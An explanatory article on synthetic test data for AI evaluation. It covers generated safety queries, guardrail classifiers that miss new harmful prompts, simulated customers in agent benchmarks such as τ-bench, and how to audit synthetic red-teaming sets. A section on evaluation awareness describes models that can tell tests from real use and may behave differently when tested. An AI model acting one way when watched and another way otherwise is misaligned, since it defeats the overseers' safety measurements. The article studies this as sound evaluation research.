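The average failure rate on the two-level queries was within 1.3 points of the average on the human-written ones. But Model C had the lowest failure rate on the human-written queries and the highest on the two-level ones. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 217 human-written and 348 two-level queries. With samples of that size, the differences among the four models on the two-level queries could easily be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why Model B's failure rate was 14 points higher than Model C's on the human-written queries and no higher on the two-level ones. The two sets of queries evidently test somewhat different weaknesses.

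The paper's headline result, a failure rate up to five times higher than on human-written queries, comes from Model C in the self-harm test. That model failed on 1.9% of the human-written queries and 9.9% of the three-level ones, which is consistent with 13 failures out of 672 and 71 out of 718. The other models failed 1.6 to 3.1 times as often on the three-level self-harm queries as on the human-written ones. In the medical test, the ratio ranged from 1.0 to 1.8.

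Even these ratios are hard to interpret. The human-written self-harm queries come from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts, so their writers may not have been addressing a chatbot. A model also rated the responses, and people found errors in 60 of the 700 ratings they checked (8.6%). That error rate is large compared with a failure rate of 1.9%, and the paper doesn't report how many of the errors were in each dataset.

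The rating rules may also have contributed. A response about self-harm could fail for not offering sources of help. Many of Model B's failures came from queries in which a supposed researcher asked about the severity of injuries. A factual answer without a helpline number might be reasonable for a researcher but still count as a failure.

Adding the third level of subtopics raised the average failure rate from 24.9% to 29.8% in the medical test and from 13.8% to 16.5% in the self-harm test. Rashid and colleagues report both increases as statistically significant, but they treated four models' answers to the same query as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

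A higher failure rate is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but it does not show that the queries resemble what people really ask. Human reviewers confirmed that nearly all the queries were about the right topic. The web sources may well have made the queries more specific, but Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the search step can invent information. Comparing the queries with real conversations on the same topics would better test whether the system achieved its aim.

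### Public prompts and new ones

Like benchmark questions, published safety prompts can leak into training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested safety classifiers, which decide whether to block a prompt before it reaches a chatbot. One, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts.

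Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, whereas many of the public ones were harmless. The paper's counts of harmless prompts are inconsistent, but its counts of harmful ones are consistent and allow a rough correction for this difference. Among harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so the difference in the mix explains almost none of the drop.

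The new prompts may have been harder, since Young created them in styles he expected to work. He also notes that the result does not prove the classifier was trained on the public prompts. To separate novelty from difficulty, one could write new prompts in the same style as the public ones and have people confirm that they are equally obvious.

### Tests that models recognise

Safety tests can also mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested. It might behave better than usual, or take more risks because it expects no real consequences. If the model can recognize tests, that is also evidence that the test conversations differ from real ones, because asking a model whether a conversation is a test is a kind of classifier two-sample test.

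In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) evaluated 12 models on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions per transcript about whether the transcript came from a test. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

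Humans wrote many of the tests, so the scores don't show how much of the recognition is due to model-written text. But another experiment showed that scores depend partly on which model wrote the text. Six models judged how much real coding sessions resembled real use, and the same six models had been the assistants in those sessions. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The assistant's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, although it should have explained none, since every session was real. This is an artifact in the sense used here because the scores partly reflected a model's writing style.

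Replacing the last few messages with new ones from the judge did not remove the effect. The judges also gave the real sessions an average score of about 0.5, where 1 means "certainly a test", so a high score for a synthetic conversation means little unless real conversations score much lower. Li and colleagues add that asking about tests may itself raise the scores a model gives. AUROC corrects for this only if scores for test and real transcripts rise equally.

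A question's format alone can make it look like a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its answers. She trained one probe the usual way, on benchmark questions and real user prompts, then had another model rewrite real prompts as benchmark questions without changing what the user wanted. She trained a second probe on a wider mix that included the rewritten prompts and the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational test.

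| Share of prompts classified as tests | Usual probe | Probe trained on the wider mix |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a conversational test | 0% | 100% |
| Real user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Real prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Harmful requests from two safety benchmarks | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. It detected none of the conversational test prompts and classified nearly all the rewritten real prompts as tests. Making real prompts sound more academic without changing their structure had almost no effect.

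Devbunova concludes that the other probe had learned the difference between testing and real use. The last row makes this doubtful, because the safety benchmarks are also tests and the probe recognised none of their prompts as such. It may instead have learned to identify the four sources in its training data. Her experiments cover only one small model, but they support treating recognition as a sign of artifacts until someone has ruled out surface cues, and only then as a sign that a model understands its situation.

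A model may be able to distinguish test prompts from real ones without saying so, so a lack of comments about being tested is not evidence that a test looks real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet more than 93.9% of the sampled responses received the lowest possible score for mentioning that the model was being tested. The probes were distinguishing a benchmark from real chats, so they may also have relied on differences in format.

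Recognizing a test distorts a model's safety score only if the model then behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes measuring this with a "Safety Validity Gap", the absolute difference between the rates at which a model complies with the same harmful requests in two contexts. If it complies with 12% of the requests when they look like a test and 20% when they look like real use, the gap is 8 percentage points.

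The gap can also miss changes that cancel out. If a model starts complying with ten requests out of 100 when they look real, but stops complying with ten others, its overall compliance rate stays the same and the gap is zero. Comparing the responses request by request would reveal all 20 changes. Some responses would change even between two runs of the same prompts in the same context, so the comparison needs a repeat run as a baseline.

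## Simulated users in tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. A fixed list of prompts is not enough to test one, because a customer's next message depends on the agent's last reply. To save time and money, many developers have a second language model play the customer.

### A model in the customer's place

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, works this way. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, the model playing the customer receives private instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if the shop has no keyboard of the right kind. The agent has the conversation, the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. Afterwards, a script compares the database with the one correct final state and checks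 that the agent's messages contain any information the customer was supposed to get. The task counts as a success only if both are right.

The agent's success rate is the share of tasks that pass, and it depends partly on the simulated customer. An agent may fail because the customer left out a detail, or succeed because the customer volunteered it. Readers tend to trust the success rate because the check is automatic and leaves no room for a judge's opinion, but the check doesn't correct for the customer's behavior.

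In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers tested their agents with different simulated customers, a difference of nearly nine points could decide which agent looked better. The rate may be highest with Sonnet 4.5 because it follows the instructions better or because it saw the tasks in training, but the experiment can't show which.

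### Errors that cancel across difficulty

Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited about 340 participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and gave each four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the 18, they ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

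The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. The rate with American participants was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

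Such errors can cancel completely, as in this invented test of 100 tasks:

| | Tasks | Success with people | Success with simulated customers | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30 | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Moderate | 50 | 48% | 60% | +12 |
| Easy | 20 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| All | 100 | 51% | 51% | 0 |

To keep gaps in opposite directions from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues use a calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps across difficulty levels. Here it is 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 12 points. How much the gaps cancel in the overall success rate depends on the mix of task difficulties, as with subgroup errors in simulated surveys. With 60 hard tasks and 20 moderate ones, the success rate would be 45.6% with people and 36% with simulated users.

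In the study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 50% of the time with simulated users, yet the calibration error was 11.7 points. The close match in overall rates was partly a coincidence, because a different selection of tasks would have given a different simulated rate.

Some of the calibration error would appear even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones, because some tasks that fail all five attempts are unlucky and would sometimes succeed if run again. Suppose that, before any runs, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for a task. If a task succeeds *s* times in five attempts, its expected success rate in new attempts with the same customers is then (*s* + 1) / 7. That is 14% for a task that always failed, 57% for one that succeeded three times and 86% for one that always succeeded. Across the six possible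 values of *s*, these expected rates differ from the original rates by an average of 8.6 points.

Under this rough assumption, luck could account for nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks. Luck explains very little of the drop from 60% to 39%. Using one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and another to score them would have removed the problem.

### One simulated customer for everybody

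The fit also varied between groups of people. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| | Agent's success rate | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The success rate with Indian participants was within four points of the rate with simulated users, but the calibration error was as large as it was for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences in success rate between countries were not statistically significant.

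Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The gap in success remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 19 points, though one of the two dialect groups in that age range had only 22 members. All participants in the first dialect group were white and all those in the second were Black, so the study can't attribute the gap to dialect alone.

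When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o, which played the customer, to use polite phrases sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level. Under the assumption used above, about 11 tasks would move even if the five runs were repeated with the old prompt, so the experiment needed such a repeat as a baseline before interpreting the moves as sensitivity to the prompt, as Seshadri and colleagues do.

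### Polite, cooperative and pleased

Simulated customers and people took about the same number of turns (16.2 and roughly 15) and wrote about as many words per turn (13.4 and roughly 12.5). But simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of those with people. A developer relying on the simulation would spend too much effort on how the agent carries out clear requests and too little on misunderstandings.

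In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 Americans play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also ran the same tasks with 31 models as customers. Three separate groups of people covered every task, so the differences between those groups provide a baseline for judging the differences between people and models.

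Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and how early, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several simple measures, such as the share of turns with a polite phrase. To compare a simulator's value *M* with the human value *H*, Zhou and colleagues compute

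100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. It used three words or fewer in 1.0% of its turns and people in 29.0%, which gives a score of 7. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of conversations agree with the human participants' ratings.

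| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 33.9 | 62.1 |
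| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest, although its calibration error was no larger than the difference between two batches of people. An agent can evidently have realistic success rates with simulated customers who behave unrealistically. The index also ranks GPT-3.5-turbo above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the calibration error is more useful than the index to someone who only needs accurate success rates.

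The simulators were unusually cooperative. In a task about returning an air purifier, a human participant answered a request for name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. People were also more likely to complain or make accusations when something went wrong.

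Simulated feedback was also too positive. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did, on a scale with a range of two points. Its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task. τ-bench's own check also agreed poorly with the participants, who judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failed to be successful.

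Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a human user by asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11% on those tasks, but its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

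### Do simulated customers make the test easier?

With people, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode". The earlier study found a smaller inflation among Americans overall, almost none among speakers of Standard American English, and the opposite error on the hardest tasks. Several differences in design could explain this:

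| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 from the shop, spread evenly over six levels | All 165, shop and airline |
| Main simulated customer | GPT-4o | 31 models |
| Basis for difficulty levels | Five runs with the simulator being judged | Average over all simulators |
| Participants | Four countries, two American dialects | United States |

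The method of sorting tasks by difficulty matters most for the hardest tasks, where sorting by five runs of the same simulator makes that simulator look too pessimistic. Averaging over 31 simulators largely avoids this. However, the calibration error in the later study is unsigned, so it does not show whether simulation was also too pessimistic about hard tasks there. The overall direction of the error also depends on the mix of tasks, because a test with many moderate tasks gives more weight to errors of optimism.

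Participants' own mistakes also matter, since the participant alone was at fault in 62.2% of the 45 failed human conversations that Seshadri and colleagues read. Some of these people may have misread their instructions, an error real customers can't make because they have no instructions. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as adequate role-play. This filter probably removed some of these failures and raised the human success rate, so the inflation might have been larger without it.

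Agents succeeded less often with four small models trained to imitate users or people than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate just because its cooperativeness helps the agent as much as its mistakes hurt.

### Comparing the whole range of behaviour

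The behavioural scores in the User-Sim Index mostly compare averages. If every simulated customer were polite in 15.3% of turns, the average for real customers, the politeness score would be perfect, even though some real customers are always polite and others never are. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the distributions instead.

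They started with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, from a public collection of chatbot logs called WildChat. A model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and a simulator pursued the same goal with a new assistant. The comparison then has three steps:

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they make requests, give context and respond to answers. The prompt forbids words specific to the task.
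2. A program converts each description into an embedding and sorts the real and simulated ones together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The program computes what share of the real and of the simulated conversations falls into each cluster, and measures the difference.

The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average. Identical distributions score 0. To check the clusters, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with the one third expected from guessing.

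| Divergence from real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched real users most closely on coding, and UserLM-8b did so on writing. UserLM-8b's results may be too favourable because it was trained on WildChat. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users and produced too many who offered thanks, greetings and farewells.

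Comparing the conversations directly would have hidden most of this. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the divergence between the raw conversations was only 0.054. The simulator received goals taken from the real conversations, so the topics were bound to match.

A simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones by their behaviour descriptions with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy. By the bound from the first section, even the lowest figure implies a total variation distance of about 0.82 or more between the descriptions. But not all of this difference comes from the simulators, because the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The baseline of 0.028 doesn't account for this mismatch, since it compares two groups of real users who had both talked to ChatGPT. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, and add that extracting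 a goal can lose context that the original user had.

They tried to narrow the gap by picking one of two simulators at random for each conversation. If one produces mostly terse users and the other mostly chatty ones, the mixture covers both. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence on coding to 0.226. When the clusters stay the same, a mixture's divergence can't exceed the average of its two members' divergences, so the better test is whether the mixture beats the better member. Six of the 11 pairs did so on coding and seven on writing. The improvement was small, and 0.226 is still eight times the baseline.

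### Damaging a dataset on purpose

Many agent tests use stored records instead of live conversations. A record contains the customer's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls (the commands it sent to its tools) and the final output. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) presents measures for synthetic records of this kind and tests those measures by damaging real datasets in known ways.

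The measures fall into three groups. Validity is the share of records in which the tool calls or output accomplish the request, usually as judged by a language model. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic records match real ones, including in how often each tool appears, which tool follows which, and how often agents succeed. Diversity is how much the synthetic records differ from one another.

Two of the fidelity measures, precision and recall, detect opposite faults. Precision is the share of synthetic records that are close to a real record, and recall is the share of real records that are close to a synthetic one. The Vendi score, a diversity measure, can be read as the effective number of different records, and is 1 if all the records are identical.

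The table shows results for T1, a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions. For the second and third rows, Wang and colleagues masked part of the text at random and had a model fill the gaps. For the fourth and fifth, they copied one conversation many times. Precision and recall measure the final outputs, and the Vendi score measures the conversations.

| | Precision | Recall | Vendi score | Average difference in agents' success rates |
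|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Half of the text masked | 0.50 | 0.79 | 14.9 | 5.6 points |
| 90% of the text masked | 0.24 | 0.69 | 25.0 | 16.0 points |
| One conversation fills 90% of the set | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 16.5 points |
| One conversation fills the whole set | 0.99 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 18.3 points |
| Generated without examples | 0.04 | 0.16 | 21.8 | 3.3 points |

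Precision detected the masking but not the copying, because 225 copies of one realistic conversation are all realistic. Recall and the Vendi score detected the copying. Masking raised the Vendi score, which measures diversity, so someone who checked only diversity would have preferred the most damaged version.

The last row is the clearest example of why success rates alone can't show whether generated conversations are realistic. Its conversations came from a general prompt with no examples, and hardly any of them resembled real ones. Yet the agents' success rates were closer to those on the original data than for any other altered version of T1 in this experiment. The tasks had changed, as they had in the benchmarks with easier generated questions, but here the average difficulty happened to stay about the same.

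Agreement between rankings was no more reliable, since the set with one repeated conversation ranked the three tested agents in the original order. Three agents can be ranked in only six ways, and these agents ranged from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, so most tests would probably rank them the same way. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, had also generated the reference tool calls and outputs for the altered conversations, which may have given it the kind of advantage that models have on benchmarks they generated.

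A third kind of damage replaced the inputs to the tool calls, or the final outputs, with wrong ones but didn't change the requests. The validity rate fell as the share of damaged records rose. Measures of tool use can't detect a wrong input, because an agent that searches for museums in the wrong city still makes one call to the same search tool.

Wang and colleagues also show how a developer might use the scores to repair a dataset in which some kinds of attraction are too rare. Changing the keywords in existing requests raised diversity from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because a request for sports venues could still lead to a reply about museums. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o-mini gave a diversity of 0.70 and a validity of 0.99. But these scores had become target statistics because they had guided the choice of repair.

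## How to audit a synthetic evaluation or red-teaming set

The researchers behind SynAE knew what was wrong with their test records because they had damaged the records themselves. An auditor usually receives a finished dataset and has to work out what its makers did. Zhang and colleagues note that most evaluations of generated data measure only how much a model improves after training on it. That doesn't suit a test set, which nobody should train on, so the auditor has to compare its records with real ones. The steps, in order, are:

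1. List every statistic that the generation loop used.
2. Reserve real data and choose held-out statistics before generation starts.
3. Recover the log of rejected items.
4. Measure how much two real samples differ from each other.
5. Compare joint structure and subgroups.
6. Run a classifier two-sample test.
7. Find out which features the classifier used.
8. Score the set with models that had no part in making it.
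9. Retest any items that the makers selected for their results.

### Before the first prompt

Suppose a bank has 1,200 real prompts in which people tried to misuse its chatbot, and wants 2,000 synthetic ones to test the next version. Its list of target statistics should include the numbers in the generation prompt, the thresholds of every filter, the scores of every judge, and any statistic, such as average length or attack success rate, that someone looked at before rewriting the prompt. If the makers can't supply a list, the auditor can reconstruct part of it from old versions of the prompts and code. A statistic may also have been a target if the synthetic and real sets agree on it more closely than sampling noise would predict.

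The bank lets the loop use 200 of its real prompts and holds back the other 1,000. All of one customer's prompts should go into the same group, because people who try to trick a chatbot often send several versions of the same request. The bank also writes down a few held-out statistics that matter for the test, such as how often people who ask for someone else's data claim to work for the bank. A statistic becomes a target if anyone changes the generator after seeing it, so the bank should keep some of them hidden until the end.

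After generation, the log of rejected items is harder to replace than real prompts, because an auditor can still collect new prompts that the makers have never seen. In *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, one model plays the pupil and another checks each of the pupil's replies for problems such as inconsistency and excessive compliance. The system regenerates rejected replies and shows the tutor only approved ones. If the checker often mistook confusion for inconsistency, the pupils in the final transcripts would be less confused than their profiles specify, and an auditor couldn't detect this from the transcripts alone.

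A useful log contains every rejected item, the reason it was rejected and the number of attempts. If no log exists, the auditor can ask the makers to generate a few hundred new items without the filter, then compare the items the filter would accept with those it would reject.

### What real data would score

The bank can measure its real-versus-real baseline by splitting the 1,000 reserved prompts at random into two halves and comparing them, then repeating this with many different splits. If 20% of the prompts mention a bank employee, the difference between two groups of 500 has a standard deviation of

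√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.025,

so gaps of up to about 5 percentage points are normal. The bank should then compare 500 real prompts with 500 synthetic ones, because larger samples differ less by chance. It should also expect some false alarms. Among 20 statistics tested at the usual 5% level, one would fail on average even if the synthetic prompts were perfect.

The baseline can vary widely between datasets. In the tests by Cannon and colleagues, the baseline gap in the worst column was 0.11 for the breast-cancer table, which has 569 rows, and 0.01 for the credit-card table, which has 284,807. After further training, GPT-2 scored 0.11 on the credit-card table. That score would have matched real data on the breast-cancer table, but it was 11 times the credit-card baseline. In two of the three tables, the two real portions also differed in their three-way and four-way relations, so an auditor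 would have little reason to fail a synthetic version for the same difference.

A score from a model judge needs a baseline too. *Amalgam* (Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a statistical model generates a few key values for each record and a language model writes the rest. To measure realism, a judge model reads several real records and rates another record from 1 to 5. The judge also rated real records that had been kept out of both generation and the reference examples. Across four datasets, these records averaged 4.4 (the paper's abstract says 4.7), Amalgam's averaged 3.8, and those from MARE, a purely statistical system, averaged 3.3. Amalgam's records therefore scored about 0.6 points below real ones, although they were 1.2 points below the top of the scale.

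In the main comparison, the same model, Qwen3 8B, wrote Amalgam's records and judged them, which may have favoured Amalgam over MARE. A judge from a different model family would have been better. The judge also received real records similar to the one it was rating, and the generator had received real records chosen by the same rule, so a near-copy of a real patient's record would probably have scored high.

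There was another problem that the judge could not have noticed. On a measure of relations between pairs of columns, where 1 means identical, Amalgam scored 0.40 and MARE 0.60. Amalgam's records looked more realistic one at a time but were less realistic as a dataset. On single columns, the two were almost equal, at 91% and 92%. (These are average p-values from a chi-squared test. Two real samples would ordinarily average about 50%, so neither figure is a grade out of 100.)

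*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether language models can spot simulated students as well as people can. Even so, a test can be designed to stop a judge from calling everything real, as the judge of the synthetic course reviews nearly did. *PEARL* (2026), which trains AI tutors, cuts real tutoring conversations off just before a student's reply, then shows evaluators the real reply and a simulated one in random order. Evaluators must pick the real one, and guessing would be right half the time. Both replies follow the same conversation, so a difference in topic can't give the answer away.

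### Coverage and precision

The next step is to compare joint structure and subgroups. The bank could group its prompts by fraud type and language, then compare the share of prompts and the attack success rate in each combination. It should choose the combinations in advance, because small groups produce large differences by chance.

Unlike tabular data, text isn't already divided into columns, so an auditor first has to describe each record by a list of features. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) uses 47 features to describe conversations between mathematics tutors and students, including message length, how often the tutor gave hints and how long the student stayed confused. These features serve as coordinates for measuring the distance between any two conversations.

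The comparison covered three generators. In the first, a language model wrote whole conversations from examples and a short scenario. In the other two, a small network planned a sequence of moves, each one something like a question from the tutor or a wrong attempt by the student, and the language model put each move into words. One planner used ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours the plans with the highest reward. The other was a generative flow network, which learns to produce each plan with probability proportional to its reward and so keeps more variety.

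As in SynAE, precision shows whether synthetic conversations lie where real ones do, but it is calculated differently. If a ball around the centre of the real data contains half of the real conversations, a perfect generator would put half of its conversations inside it too. The same should hold for balls containing 10%, 90% or any other share of the real conversations. The score is 1 minus twice the average gap between the real and synthetic shares, so a precision of 0.87 means an average gap of 6.5 percentage points.

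Coverage corresponds to SynAE's recall. A real conversation counts as covered if a synthetic conversation is at least as close to it as its fifth-nearest real neighbour. The coverage score uses the same scale.

Asthana and colleagues added two further checks. A synthetic conversation counts as authentic unless it is closer to a real training conversation than that conversation's own nearest real neighbour is. It counts as an outlier if it is further from the training data than 95% of held-out real conversations are. These are the results for tutoring, with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the text:

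| | Precision | Coverage | Authentic | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out real conversations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 70% | 5% |
| Language model alone | 0.44 | 0.09 | 96% | 23% |
| Reinforcement-learning planner | 0.81 | 0.17 | 92% | 0.6% |
| Flow-network planner | 0.87 | 0.57 | 85% | 12% |

The two planners have similar precision, but coverage shows that the reinforcement-learning planner kept producing the same typical conversations and missed most of the others. Authenticity is easy to misread without the first row. The language model on its own scored highest because its conversations were so unlike real ones that they could hardly be copies. Real conversations scored 70%, so the target for a generator should be 70% rather than 100%.

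Both planners learned from rewards based on the same features as the scores, so precision and coverage were target statistics for them but not for the language model alone. The two planners are easier to compare because they shared a reward. The features recorded the planned moves, and nobody checked whether the written messages carried them out. If a plan called for a hint and the language model gave away the answer, the scores would still count a hint.

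The advantage was less clear for a second set of conversations, which were about emotional support. With Gemini 2.5 Flash generating the text, the flow-network version had higher coverage than the language model alone (0.50 versus 0.42) but lower precision (0.52 versus 0.78).

A test on real conversations gives more independent support. Asthana and colleagues trained classifiers on each synthetic tutoring set to predict whether a student's confusion had been resolved, then tested them on real conversations. The F1 score was 0.65 for the flow-network data, 0.50 for data from the language model alone and 0.29 for the reinforcement-learning data. A classifier trained on real conversations scored 0.79, and always predicting the most common outcome scored 0.37.

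### Training a classifier to find the difference

Coverage and precision depend on features chosen in advance, but a classifier with access to the full text can search for differences that nobody thought of. The bank trains one on some of its real and synthetic prompts, then tests it on 200 others, half of them real. The classifier gets 120 right, or 60%.

If the classifier were guessing, its accuracy would have a standard error of

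√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The result is 10 points above chance, so z = 10 / 3.5 ≈ 2.8. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% only about one time in 200.

The bank may conclude that its synthetic prompts differ from the real ones. The total variation distance between them is at least roughly 0.20, by the bound 2 × accuracy − 1. Because the sample is small, though, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 53% to 67%, so the bound could be as low as 0.06. The result doesn't show what the difference is or whether it matters for testing the chatbot.

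The bank looks at the features that most influence the classifier's answers and notices that the synthetic prompts are longer. It pairs each real prompt with a synthetic one of similar length, drops the unpaired prompts, and retrains the classifier. On another 200 unseen prompts, the accuracy is 53%, which is 0.8 standard errors above 50% and well within the range expected by chance.

The prompts may still be unrealistic in ways other than length, because the confidence interval now runs from 46% to 60% and the classifier's true accuracy could be almost 60%. The fall from 60% to 53% could also be due to chance, since the difference between two such results has a standard error of about 5 points. The bank would need about 2,200 test prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 53%.

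A larger sample would not rule out a difference either, because the classifier may be unable to detect it. In the four-cell example of age and illness, a classifier that used one variable at a time stayed at 50% although the total variation distance was 0.30. A simple classifier that counts words could likewise miss an unrealistic order of events in a conversation. The bank can report only that this classifier found no difference in this sample after matching on length. The second test also excluded prompts without a partner of similar length, which remain in the full dataset.

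Three precautions make the test more reliable. The auditor should remove formatting differences that come only from how the files were stored, such as the "Answer:" that ends every human-written question in the audited power-seeking test. Anyone who tries ten classifiers should choose one before looking at the final test prompts. The auditor should also check how well the same classifier separates two real samples, such as last year's prompts and this year's. If its accuracy there is 58%, then 60% accuracy at separating synthetic prompts from real ones is much less worrying.

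An auditor can remove a group of features to see how much of the detectable difference depends on them. Asthana and colleagues took the sequence of moves from real tutoring conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new text for it. They scored how well a classifier could separate the two sets, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely), and got 44.5. Without six surface features, such as message length and the number of messages, the score fell to 2.7, close to the 1.7 for two real samples, so nearly all the detectable difference was in those features. For the flow-network conversations, removing the same features lowered the score only from 80.1 to 65.1, so most of the difference was in other features.

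### When a cue is present but may not be used

An evaluation set can also contain cues that give away the right answers. A classic test comes from inference datasets, where the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, several research groups trained classifiers on the second sentence alone, and the classifiers did far better than chance. One cue was that people who wrote contradictions often used words such as "not" or "nobody". The same test works on a multiple-choice benchmark if the auditor hides the question and shows only the answer options.

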